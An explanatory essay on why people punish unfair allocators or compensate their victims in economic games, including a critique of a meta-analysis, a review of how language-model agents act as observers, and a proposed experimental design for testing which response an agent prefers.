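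Jordan and Rand suggest a reason why people still intervene when nobody is watching. In everyday life, others often find out what someone has done, and checking each time whether they will takes effort and can make a person look calculating. People may therefore do better to act by default as if their reputation is at stake, and this habit can carry over into an anonymous experiment. The habit may work through sincere outrage, so people need not be thinking about their reputation.

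If so, anonymous observers should still respond to cues that would matter in public. In anonymous experiments with 6,076 people, participants punished selfishness more when they had no chance to share money with someone else, as the signalling model predicts for people with an audience. Participants in other experiments, with 8,440 people, also reported more outrage when they had no chance to share. The effect on punishment was stronger among less deliberative people, who should rely more on habit, but only when the choice was anonymous. People who had refused to share might also have punished less to avoid hypocrisy, though Jordan and Rand report some evidence that this is not the whole explanation.

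These experiments make it plausible that habits formed in public influence anonymous punishment. They did not test compensation, though the same reasoning could apply to it. Habit is unlikely to explain everything, because people acting purely out of habit would behave the same way in secret as in public. Li and colleagues' students behaved differently in secret, and Batistoni and colleagues' observers spent less on both compensation and punishment when nobody would see their choice.

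## Which response makes later behaviour fairer?

Punishment gives an allocator a reason to share, because an unfair split may cost them money. Compensating the victim does not change the allocator's payoff, so it can affect later behaviour only through what people think or feel about it. Experiments show fairly clearly that people share and cooperate more when someone can punish them. The evidence on compensation comes from five comparisons in two papers, and their average effect is about half the size a recent meta-analysis reports.

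### The price of being unfair

An allocator who keeps 80 of 100 units instead of 50 gains 30. If an observer penalizes this split by F units with probability p, the allocator loses pF on average, so someone who cares only about their average earnings will share evenly only if pF is greater than 30. A penalty that is certain must exceed 30, and one that comes half the time must exceed 60. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by p. Economists usually trace this reasoning to Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime and punishment.

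The allocator has only 80 units to lose, so if observers punish 37.5% of the time or less, even taking everything would not deter a selfish allocator. About 7% of observers in the Mark and Rick experiments punished a single unfair split. If every punisher had taken all of Mark's $80, he would have expected to lose $5.60. Fehr and Fischbacher's observers punished more, but an allocator who kept everything still ended up with more than one who shared evenly.

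Allocators also have to believe that sharing will protect them from punishment. If observers punish fair allocators with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 30. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* tested a weaker link between unfairness and punishment. Allocators could keep $20 or split it evenly, and a punisher could remove $5 or $10 in either case. Some allocators learned that the punisher would receive a bonus for punishing, which gives a punisher a reason to penalise fair and unfair allocators alike. The bonus destabilised cooperation. It may also have made the penalty look like greed instead of disapproval.

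The table compares the responses when each one follows an 80/20 split half the time. It gives average payoffs.

| Response | Allocator | Allocator's gain over an even split | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Penalty of 30 | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| Penalty of 60 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Observer gives the victim 30 | 80 | 30 | 35 |
| Allocator pays the victim 30 | 65 | 15 | 35 |
| Allocator pays the victim 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

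Restitution, in which the allocator pays the victim, can both repair the harm and deter unfairness. If an allocator gains 30 by being unfair and always has to pay 30 to the victim, they gain nothing overall. If they have to pay only half the time, they still expect to gain 15. Doubling the payment to 60 reduces the expected gain to zero, and any larger payment creates an expected loss.

The larger payment restores the even split only on average. A victim who receives it ends with 80 units, while one whose case goes unnoticed is left with 20. An enforcer could instead make the allocator pay 30 units to the victim and a 30-unit fine to somebody else. The allocator would face the same expected loss, and each compensated victim would end with 50.

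### How compensation could make allocators less fair

Compensation could also create moral hazard, where allocators take less care to avoid harming the victim because someone else would cover the victim's loss. The risk comes from allocators who have some concern for the victim, since purely selfish ones take no such care to begin with.

Suppose an allocator keeps 50 + s units and dislikes leaving the victim with less than 50. If this dislike grows with the square of the victim's final shortfall, the allocator's utility might be:

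U = s − shortfall²/20

With no observer, the allocator does best by choosing a shortfall of s = 10, so the victim gets 40. If an observer will reliably make up half of any shortfall, the remaining shortfall is s/2, so U = s − s²/80, and the best choice is s = 40. The allocator then gives 10 and the observer adds 20, leaving the victim with 30, which is 10 less than with no observer.

If the observer made up the whole shortfall at their own expense, the victim would always end with 50, and the allocator could keep all 100 units without any discomfort.

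These results depend on what the allocator cares about and expects. An allocator who wants to act fairly, and not just to see the victim end up with enough, has no reason to give less because a stranger will compensate the victim. Compensation the allocator didn't expect can't affect the division already made, though it may affect the next one.

### What the experiments found

*The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) combined 130 comparisons from 40 papers, with 10,289 participants. Each comparison set how much people shared or cooperated when a third party could intervene against how much they did when there was no third party or one who only watched. The interventions included money, praise, criticism and gossip.

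The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The overall effect was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.88. The researchers found signs that some studies with weak effects had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.52.

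| What the third party could do | Comparisons | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | 82 | 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Reward | 23 | 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.84 |
| Compensate | 5 | 0.80 | 0.36 to 1.25 |
| Punish and reward | 17 | 0.89 | 0.58 to 1.12 |

At face value, the table shows compensation working as well as punishment. Shen and colleagues urge caution because the compensation figure comes from only five comparisons, but it also has a more serious problem.

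The five effects they list for compensation are 0.57, 0.38, 0.32, −0.35 and 1.02, and their unweighted average is 0.39. A weighted average could reach 0.80 only by giving most of the weight to the 1.02, which comes from a group of just 18 people. The calculation most likely included three more comparisons, in which the third party could both punish and compensate. The table's four rows add up to 127 comparisons, but the degrees of freedom in the accompanying significance test fit all 130. The full list has exactly three comparisons of this combined type, with effects of 0.62, 2.50 and 0.53.

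A rough recalculation from the variances that Shen and colleagues report supports this explanation. It gives an effect of about 0.81 for all eight comparisons and 0.37 for the five that tested compensation alone. The approximate confidence interval for the 0.37 estimate is −0.4 to 1.1, which is compatible with a large effect or none. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the effect of 2.50, which is from a 2015 experiment on payments for expropriated property. The title of that paper describes a punishment mechanism.

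The meta-analysis also compares the two responses directly, and compensation's effect is 0.28 lower than punishment's. That would make compensation's effect about 0.52, although the interval for the difference runs from −0.85 to 0.29.

The estimate for punishment is much more secure because it averages 82 comparisons, so no single mistake could change it very much. Still, the punishment and compensation comparisons differ in many ways besides the type of response. Computers carried out many of the punishments, often every time someone broke the rule, whereas all five compensation comparisons involved human observers who had to pay. A fairer test would give the power to punish and the power to compensate to similar observers in the same game.

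### Two direct comparisons

The two papers that supply the five compensation effects also tested punishment. *Leading-by-example and third-party punishment* (Heim and Huber, 2019) used what Shen and colleagues class as a repeated dictator game. *The effect of third-party intervention on normative behavior of bystanders* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used one-off dictator games. In both papers, the comparison group had a third party who could watch but not intervene.

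| Study | Effect of punishment | Effect of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Huber | 0.44 and 4.98 | 0.57 and 0.38 |
| Guo, Zhao and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Guo, Zhao and colleagues, Experiment 2, first set of groups | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Guo, Zhao and colleagues, Experiment 2, second set of groups | 0.82 | 1.02 |

Shen and colleagues record only 12 participants in each of Heim and Huber's groups, so the confidence interval around each compensation effect extends about 0.8 in either direction and includes zero. They flagged the punishment effect of 4.98 as an outlier, and it is hard to believe because behavioural experiments almost never produce differences of five standard deviations. The other three effects are moderate and too imprecise to rank.

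Guo, Zhao and colleagues had larger groups. Their first experiment had 87 people in the punishment group, 72 in the compensation group and 92 in the comparison group. Punishment and compensation had the same effect, and the groups were large enough that a difference of much more than 0.3 standard deviations is unlikely. In the second experiment, the effects of punishment and compensation both changed sign between the two sets of groups. Whatever caused the reversal seems to have mattered more than whether the observer punished or compensated.

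This is the best evidence that compensation can match punishment, but it concerns bystanders, who see a third party intervene in someone else's case. Deterrence works on people who expect to be punished for their own unfairness, so an experiment could find that punishment and compensation influence bystanders equally even if only punishment deters.

The results also offer little support for moral hazard, since four of the five compensation effects are positive and the interval around the negative one includes zero. But moral hazard should be strongest when allocators know that someone will help the victim, and in these experiments they could not count on that because observers had to pay to help.

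### Is punishment's effect just deterrence?

If people respond to punishment because of what they expect to lose, a more likely or more severe penalty should have a larger effect. Shen and colleagues found some support for this. They measured severity as the smallest penalty or reward available, divided by the most someone could gain from a single violation. The effect was 0.28 larger for each increase of 1 in this ratio, and about 0.01 larger for each additional percentage point of probability, although the second result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

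The clearest pattern comes from a 2011 dissertation by Chen Sijing, which contributed ten comparisons to the meta-analysis. Allocators in a dictator game faced different probabilities of punishment, and the effect on their behaviour rose from 0.76 when the probability was 10% to 2.26 when it was 90%.

The rise fits deterrence, but the effect at a 10% chance of punishment does not. Even if the observer took everything, that chance would cost the allocator, on average, only a tenth of what they had kept. A selfish allocator should accept that risk. Those who gave more must have strongly disliked risk, misjudged the odds or responded to something other than the expected cost.

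In experiments by Windrich and colleagues (2024), allocators hardly responded to punishments whose smallest step was 10%, 20% or 60% of the possible gain. The effects were 0.04, 0.13 and 0.23, and with the sample sizes that Shen and colleagues list, none is clearly different from zero. Brañas-Garza and Ottone compared a standard dictator game with one in which a third player could punish the allocator, to see whether allocators would find the threat credible. Their paper's title says that third-party punishment is more effective on women. The effects were 0.77 for women and 0.41 for men, but with only 12 to 23 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference. (The meta-analysis mistakenly counts this as a study of rewards.) Across all the studies, the proportion of women made no clear difference.

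Guo, Liu and Cheng (2024) write in *Deterrence or signal?* that researchers widely accept deterrence as the main reason third-party punishment works, but that many findings contradict this. They propose instead that an observer who pays to intervene signals which norm applies. If they are right, an observer could influence later behaviour by compensating the victim, without threatening the allocator.

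### How compensation could work without a penalty

Someone who sees a stranger give up money to help the victim may conclude that other people consider the split wrong. They also see that at least one person cares enough about fairness to act. Psychologists call the first kind of belief an injunctive norm (what people approve of) and the second a descriptive norm (what people do). Both can make someone share more in their next game, even if nobody will be watching. Shen and colleagues report that Guo, Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this, since people's perceptions of the norm partly explained how an intervention affected their behaviour.

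On this account, an observer who pays to intervene should send a stronger message than one who intervenes for free. The meta-analysis found little sign of that. The average effect was 0.80 when the third party had to pay and 0.70 when they did not, which was not a significant difference. The average effect was 0.92 for computers and 0.67 for people, and that difference was not significant either. A computer gives up nothing and has no opinion about fairness, so personal sacrifice can't be essential to the effect. But computers also apply penalties more predictably, and participants may regard their rules as a statement of what the experimenter considers right.

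Compensation may show disapproval less clearly than punishment does, because people also help those who have not been wronged. In the third Mark and Rick experiment, compensation was only 1.7 times as common when the allocator was always unfair as when the allocator was always fair. An onlooker who did not know how the money had been divided could therefore learn little about the division from seeing compensation. Punishment was ten times as common after unfairness, though that ratio is imprecise because only about two people punished the fair allocator. An onlooker who can see both the split and the response has less need to infer what the observer thought of the split, but could still mistake compensation for generosity towards someone poor, whereas punishment is hard to interpret as anything but disapproval.

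An allocator who sees a stranger compensate their victim may also feel guilty and share more next time. Pacific Standard's *Guilt* describes experiments by Ilona de Hooge and colleagues in which guilt led people to compensate those they had wronged, but often with money taken from a third person instead of their own. A guilty allocator may therefore treat one victim better at someone else's expense, which would not make their behaviour fairer overall. The observer's payment might also relieve the guilt, since the victim no longer needs anything from the allocator.

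### When people treat a fine as a price

Punishment may also crowd out people's own concern for justice, according to Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) in *The source of punishment matters*. They note that selfish behaviour may increase when the penalty is small or unlikely, but that punishment may avoid this harm if it signals a positive social norm.

The best-known example comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The number of late parents at these centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped.

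The deterrence calculation cannot explain this, because a fine should never make lateness more attractive. Parents may have felt obliged not to impose on the teachers, then come to see the fine as payment for extra childcare. Or they may have learned from the fine how mild the consequences of lateness would be. Either could explain why removing the fine did not restore the old behaviour.

Small rewards can backfire in a similar way. Shen and colleagues list results from a 2024 study by Asulin, Heller and Munichor that offered adolescents rewards for sharing. A payment worth 1% of the possible gain from selfishness made them share less (an effect of −0.88). A payment ten times as large made them share more (0.39), and a social reward without money had the largest effect (1.17). Someone who would have shared out of kindness may find a token payment insulting, or may start to consider whether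 sharing is worth the money.

How an authority describes a payment could therefore matter as much as its size. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) compared fines presented as retribution with fines presented as compensation. They state their result in the title, *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively and extracted publicly*. Describing a fine as compensation suggests that the payer has made up for the harm, whereas describing it as retribution conveys that the act was wrong.

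This matters for restitution because an allocator who must return 30 units to the victim may conclude that unfair splits are acceptable as long as they pay when caught. Dividing a payment of 60 into 30 for the victim and 30 openly described as a fine might avoid that impression, and the victim would still recover the loss.

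## What do language-model agents do when they see an unfair division?

Most language models tested as observers readily punish unfair allocators. In the largest study, they punished at least twice as often as people did. But these observers could only punish or do nothing. No published study appears to have let a language model choose between punishing the allocator and compensating the victim. The closest evidence comes from group games in which agents can reward as well as punish, and from a game in which an agent can pay for a loss it caused.

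### Four models in a punishment-only game

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study. In each of 60 rounds, an observer learned that two players had earned 30 points together and that one of them, the allocator, had kept between 15 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could either accept the division or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the allocator's payoff to zero. The victim gained nothing from the punishment.

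The observers were 1,017 Chinese adults and four language models. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) and o3-mini (January 2025) from OpenAI, and V3 (March 2025) and R1 (May 2025) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers had each model take the role of every human participant in turn, giving it the person's age, gender and questionnaire scores and telling it to forget that it was an AI. They collected the models' choices in June and July 2025, and newer models have since superseded all four.

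When the division was unequal, people punished 40% of the time, o3-mini 82%, GPT-3.5 92%, R1 93% and V3 98%. The table shows the rates for an equal split and for the least and most unequal splits. The figures are sums of coefficients from Liu and colleagues' regression tables.

| Observer | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, price of 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, price of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
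| People | 20% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| V3 | 0% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| R1 | 13% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 90% |

People punished gradually more often as the split became more unequal. When punishment was free, they punished 39% of 16:14 splits, 69% of 17:13 splits and 84% of 20:10 splits. V3 and o3-mini almost never punished an equal split, but when punishment was free they almost always punished a 16:14 split, in which the allocator kept only one point more than half.

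The instructions may have encouraged this jump, because they stated that giving the other player exactly 15 might be fair and that any other allocation was not absolutely fair. Liu and colleagues write that people and models received the same rules, but a model may apply that wording more literally than a person would.

GPT-3.5 punished even equal splits, 42% of them when punishment was free and 83% when it cost 4 points. It refused more than 90% of the prompts until the researchers added a message describing the task as hypothetical and without real consequences. Its results are weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

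### Checking the odds ratios

Liu and colleagues compare the models with people using odds ratios. The odds of punishing are the probability of punishing divided by the probability of not punishing, and each ratio is a model's odds divided by people's. They report ratios of 34.8 for GPT-3.5, 11.7 for o3-mini, 44.9 for R1 and 8.4 for V3, so V3 looks like the least punitive of the four.

Each ratio should equal *e* raised to the power of its regression coefficient, and the first three do. V3's coefficient is 18.33, which gives about 91 million, so the printed 8.4 must be a mistake. The correct figure is not a useful measure of V3's severity either, because V3's choices hardly varied and this kind of regression produces enormous coefficients when an outcome is almost certain.

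The other ratios compare the odds of punishing, not how often each group punished. GPT-3.5's odds were about 35 times people's, but at an average split and an average price, the regression's estimated probability of punishing was about 94% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for people.

### How much the price mattered

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were less sensitive to cost than people were. V3 punished almost regardless of the cost, and GPT-3.5 tended to punish more as the cost rose. R1's punishment rate fell, but by much less than people's did.

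Raising the price of punishment from 0 to 9 points deterred o3-mini less than people when the split was 20:10, but more when it was 16:14. For the 20:10 split, punishment fell by 52 percentage points among people and 18 in o3-mini. For the 16:14 split, it fell by 30 percentage points among people and 64 in o3-mini. o3-mini's choices therefore reflected both the price and the seriousness of the violation, but it would pay far more than most people to punish a serious one.

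Each point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants, so the most expensive punishment cost a person about one US cent. The models' prompt described the points as dollars, but the models lost nothing by spending them. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds to a stated price, and a model that ignores a stated price might still respond to a loss that affects its own task.

The payoffs also show that an observer who cared only about equality between the two players, or only about their total, would have no reason to punish in this game. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves the allocator with nothing and the victim with 14, so it destroys 16 points and turns a gap of 2 points into a gap of 14 in the other direction. Even with a 20:10 split, the gap is 10 points before and after. The models' choices fit a rule that unfair allocators should lose out. They also fit a looser rule that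 unfairness calls for some response, since punishment was the only response available. Envy could also explain them, because the observer had less than the allocator.

### What asking about emotions does

In the main study, observers rated how positive or negative they felt, and how strongly, before and after they chose. More negative ratings were associated with more punishment. After excluding equal splits and adjusting for cost, the correlation between positive feeling and punishing was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1, −0.44 for V3, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

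In a second study, Liu and colleagues removed the ratings of how participants felt, and both people and models punished less. The ratings had about the same effect on o3-mini as on people, a larger effect on R1 and V3, and by far the largest on GPT-3.5. Asking the models how they felt therefore accounts for some of the high punishment rates in the main study.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that the models had to write their ratings before their choice, and what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. After a strongly negative rating, accepting the division would look inconsistent. This would explain why the ratings had the largest effects on GPT-3.5 and V3, which do not reason in writing before they answer. To check whether giving any numerical answer would have the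 same effect, the researchers had some people solve sums instead of rating their emotions. The sums did not increase punishment, but they report this comparison only for people.

Even if the ratings reflect something like anger, they would not show that the models prefer punishment to compensation. Angry people often compensate the victim when they can, and these models did not have that option.

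### Differences between models

In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave almost the same task to 54 people and five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Newer models have superseded all five. Two of the researchers also worked on *Outraged AI*, so the studies are not fully independent.

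V3 was again the most punitive, and the price had little effect on its choices. The two GPT models punished about as often as people did overall, but more often than people when the split was very unfair. Llama-3 punished often, with little difference between small and large violations or between low and high prices. Qwen-2.5 rarely punished. Language models therefore differ in how readily they punish, even in a game that offers no other way to respond.

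The same model can also behave differently in similar experiments. Zhou and colleagues report that the GPT models reliably left fair allocators alone, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 punished many of them. Both teams gave the model descriptions of people to imitate, but the descriptions differed, and the versions of GPT-3.5 may have differed too.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the agents how willing they would be to help someone, donate, volunteer and otherwise benefit people. Llama-3 gave the lowest ratings and V3 the next lowest, yet both punished often. Qwen-2.5 gave ratings similar to GPT-4o's but rarely punished. GPT-3.5, which gave the highest ratings, punished fairly often. Five models provide only weak evidence about any general relationship, and the ratings measure stated intentions towards people who had not been wronged. But the results suggest that researchers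 cannot use a model's willingness to punish to measure its willingness to help.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models are developing towards human behaviour, much as children do, because the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, resembled people more closely than GPT-3.5 and V3 did. The release dates do not support a simple progression, since the version of V3 they tested came out about two months after o3-mini yet was less like people. Reasoning is a more plausible explanation than release date, but the study had only two reasoning models, and they differed considerably from each other. R1 punished unfair splits about as often as GPT-3.5 did.

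*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses another punishment-only design. The model and two other participants start with 100 points each, and the model can spend 6 points to remove 30 from one of the others or do nothing. Each point spent removes five, a higher impact ratio than in most of the human experiments. Neither option changes the third participant's payoff.

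### Audiences and personas

People punish more when others can see them, partly because punishing a selfish person can make the punisher look trustworthy. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested whether agents would reproduce the results of Jordan and colleagues' experiments on this effect. 64.8% of the agents punished when their choices were public, and 48.9% did when their choices were private.

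This resemblance to people depended on how the researchers set up the agents. Each agent had a distinct persona. Without personas, every agent punished, even though the researchers had set the model to give fairly varied answers. Agents deciding whom to trust trusted punishers and non-punishers equally unless the prompt told them to consider what their partner had done.

The differences between agents in these studies therefore come largely from the people they are imitating. Agents built from one model are not independent observers, so a sample of a thousand makes the averages precise but does not show how other models would behave.

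### Rewards and punishments in groups

In some public goods games, agents can reward or punish one another after contributing to the common fund. Other members' contributions affect these agents' own payoffs, so they are not outside observers. But unlike the observers in the punishment-only games, they can raise someone's payoff as well as lower it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared several models with people who had played such a game in a 2006 experiment. People used punishment 1.66 times as much as reward. Every model used reward more than punishment, with ratios of punishment to reward from 0 to 0.88, and no model without built-in reasoning had a ratio above 0.5. The paper describes all the models as strongly preferring rewards, which fits a ratio near 0 but not one of 0.88.

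The models may have had fewer selfish members to punish, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because agents running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, only slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed. The results are consistent with either a preference for encouraging cooperation by pleasant means or a general reluctance to take money from anyone.

A reward is only partly comparable to compensation, because an agent that rewards generous members might still give the victim of an unfair division nothing.

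When agents can only punish, they sometimes punish the wrong members. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a punishment stage to a public goods game, as in the human experiment it was based on. The agents tended to punish members who had contributed more. The exception was a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which punished low contributors.

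Agents that punish high contributors give everyone a reason to contribute less. The observers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, apart from GPT-3.5, were much better at picking out violators, but they had an easier task because their instructions specified which division was fair. Agents in a public goods game have to work out for themselves what counts as a fair contribution.

Some newer experiments give particular agents the power to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adapts public goods games by adding managers and elections and controlling how visible punishments are. An elected manager is closer to an enforcer than an ordinary group member is, but still belongs to the group whose behaviour is at issue.

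### When the agent caused the loss

The most recent evidence on repair comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral AI's Mistral Large 3 between August and October 2026. At least the Claude, GPT and Gemini models already have successors.

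The researchers told each model the result of a round that it had supposedly just played against another copy of itself. In the most relevant case, the model had defected while its opponent had cooperated, so the model received no penalty and the opponent received 10 penalty points. The model could then apologise, and if it did, it could also take over some of the opponent's penalty, point for point. This is restitution, because the player who caused the loss compensates the opponent.

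All four models apologised every time, but they differed widely in how often they paid.

| Model | Times it paid, out of 30 | Average payment | Times both players then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 |

Gemini paid least often, but its average payment was exactly 5 points, the amount that would leave both players with equal penalties. The other models' average payments left the opponent worse off than the player who had defected. As in the punishment games, the models lost nothing real by paying, because the experiment ended after one more choice and the adjusted penalties did not affect anything else.

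Cooperation did not reliably follow payment. GPT-5.5 and Gemini always cooperated after paying, and so did their opponents. After Mistral paid, its opponent defected in 29 of 30 trials. Both players cooperated in 9 of the 16 trials where Claude apologised without paying, and in 3 of the 14 where it paid. With so few trials, chance could explain that difference (p ≈ 0.07). The models also chose whether to pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues rightly do not conclude that payment caused what followed.

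Mistral also paid every time both players had defected, although the opponent had lost no more than Mistral had. The other three models never paid in that case. No model paid after it had cooperated, but then there was either no victim, because both players had cooperated, or no penalty to reduce, because only the opponent had defected. The experiment therefore did not test whether the models would pay for harm that another player had caused, as an observer does when compensating a victim.

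### What these results suggest about the missing choice

A model that punishes 98% of unequal splits in punishment-only games may still prefer to compensate the victim. We can't tell from those games whether its rule is to make unfair allocators lose out or to do something about unfairness. Under the first rule, it would keep punishing when compensation became available, while under the second it might switch. Many people behave as if they follow the second rule, since they punish less when they can compensate.

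The preference for rewards in public goods games is one reason to expect some models to compensate victims. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, provides another. It found that several models, when told to allocate resources fairly, tended to favour collective welfare over equal shares. A model with the same priority when observing an unfair division would compensate the victim, because compensation increases the total held by the allocator and victim, while punishment reduces it.

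But concern for the total did not stop Liu and colleagues' models from punishing. V3 would destroy 16 points because an allocator had kept one point more than was fair. The difference may be due to the models' roles, since Cookson and colleagues told models to be fair when distributing benefits, while Liu and colleagues told them to imitate a person watching somebody else be unfair. Models acting as observers may apply a rule about wrongdoing that doesn't come up when they are distributing benefits.

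R1's written reasoning contains some evidence of such a rule. It used more words associated with anger and disgust when it punished than when it accepted a division. After punishing in earlier rounds, it also tended to use more negative language, and it tended to punish more when its language was more negative. Liu and colleagues did not find this escalation in people. The escalation could lead R1 to keep punishing even if it had another option, although R1 could just as easily write angrily while choosing to compensate.

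The rates from punishment-only games probably still overstate how often these models would punish if they could also compensate. V3 and R1 already punish so often that adding an option could hardly raise their rates but could lower them a great deal. Few of these agents would likely keep their money instead. V3 and R1 punished at least 85% of unequal splits even when punishing cost them 9 of their 10 points, and a second way to intervene gives them no obvious reason to do nothing.

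The share that would compensate is much harder to predict. Models respond more uniformly than people do, so a small change in what a model favours could switch nearly all of its choices between compensating and punishing. One model might compensate almost every time and another punish almost every time, so their average would describe neither. The models from 2026 are even harder to predict, because the published tests of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 cover only how they respond to losses in their own games.

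## How could one test which response an AI agent prefers?

To find out which response an agent prefers, an experimenter has to offer punishment and compensation on equal terms, then vary the terms and wording to see whether the agent's choice stays the same. The design below adapts experiments on human observers to language models, whose answers can depend on small details such as the order of the options.

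### The basic choice

In each trial, the agent reads how one party divided 100 units with another (50:50, 60:40, 70:30, 80:20 or 90:10). The agent holds units of its own and can lower the first party's balance, raise the second party's balance, or change nothing. The even split serves as a baseline, because an agent that raises the second party's balance just as often after an even split as after an uneven one is being generous rather than compensating a victim.

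Both interventions cost 10 units and change the target's balance by the same amount, which is 15 in some trials and 30 in others. The smaller change is needed for 60/40 splits, where adding 30 would put the victim ahead of the allocator. Because the cost and the size of the change are equal, the choice depends on the total and on how the agent's holdings compare with the others'. Starting the agent with 50 units in half the trials and 100 in the rest helps separate these two influences. After an 80/20 split and a change of 30, the advantage of compensation is 60β + 60ω if the agent starts with 100 units, compared with the earlier −40α + 20β + 60ω if it starts with 50. An agent that cares only about the total has the same preference with either starting amount, while one that dislikes having less than others leans more towards punishment when it starts with 50.

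"Make no change" is a deliberately neutral label. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) let agents punish or "accept" the allocation, as did Liu and colleagues. Given that wording, an agent might punish only to avoid endorsing an unfair split. Omitting the option would be worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral, and a forced choice would have turned these into apparent preferences.

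An agent may make no change because it finds the price too high or because it has no preference between the interventions. Some trials therefore make both interventions free, and others add an option that picks one of them at random.

The three actions appear in all six possible orders equally often, because order can affect a model's choice. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small models that anyone can download and found that swapping the order of two actions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Balancing the orders averages out this bias but can also hide it, because a model that always picks the first option would choose each action a third of the time and look undecided. The experimenter should therefore report the results for each order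 separately.

### Controls

| Change to the basic choice | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove compensation | The agent punishes only when it cannot help |
| Remove punishment | The agent compensates only when it can also punish |
| A computer makes the division | The agent responds to unequal payoffs, whoever caused them |
| One intervention costs 10 units but has no effect | The agent follows the description of an action and ignores its result |
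| Penalties go into a shared account, which also funds compensation | The agent avoids punishment only because it destroys money |

Suppose an agent compensates in 60% of unfair trials, punishes in 20% and makes no change in 20%. If punishment rises to 80% when compensation is unavailable, the agent wants to intervene by whatever means it has. If punishment stays at 20%, the agent does not treat it as a substitute for compensation. A standard utility model with random noise predicts 50% punishment, because it keeps the ratio of punishment to inaction the same.

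Shortening the menu can also affect choices by itself. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) notes that people behave less generously in a dictator game when they can take money as well as give it. So in half of the trials where an action is missing, the menu should still list that action and mark it as unavailable.

The shared account makes the two responses equally efficient. After an 80/20 split, punishment moves 30 units from the allocator into the account, and compensation moves 30 units from the account to the victim. Either response reduces the total only by the 10 units the agent spends. An agent that still avoids punishment must have a reason other than waste.

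The experimenter also needs to know whether the agent understood the payoffs. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, checked the arithmetic of ten older models in dictator games and found that they calculated the payoffs correctly in 5% to 96% of trials. The experimenter should check this after the agent chooses, because questions asked beforehand can change the choice, as Liu and colleagues' questions about emotions did.

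### What fitted weights add

Next, the experimenter varies the price of one intervention while holding its effect fixed, and in other trials varies its effect while holding the price fixed. The observer in the earlier numerical example gets a utility of 39 from compensating and 37 from punishing. This observer switches to punishment if the price of compensation rises from 10 to more than 11.25 units, or if compensation adds only 10 units instead of 30, which lowers the utility of compensating to 29.

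An observer with ω = 1 cares only about their own money and the others' total. This observer also compensates on equal terms, but continues until the price reaches 30 units, then keeps the money, and never punishes at any price. Without random errors, both observers would compensate in 100% of the equal-terms trials, so only the fitted weights show how differently they would behave if prices changed.

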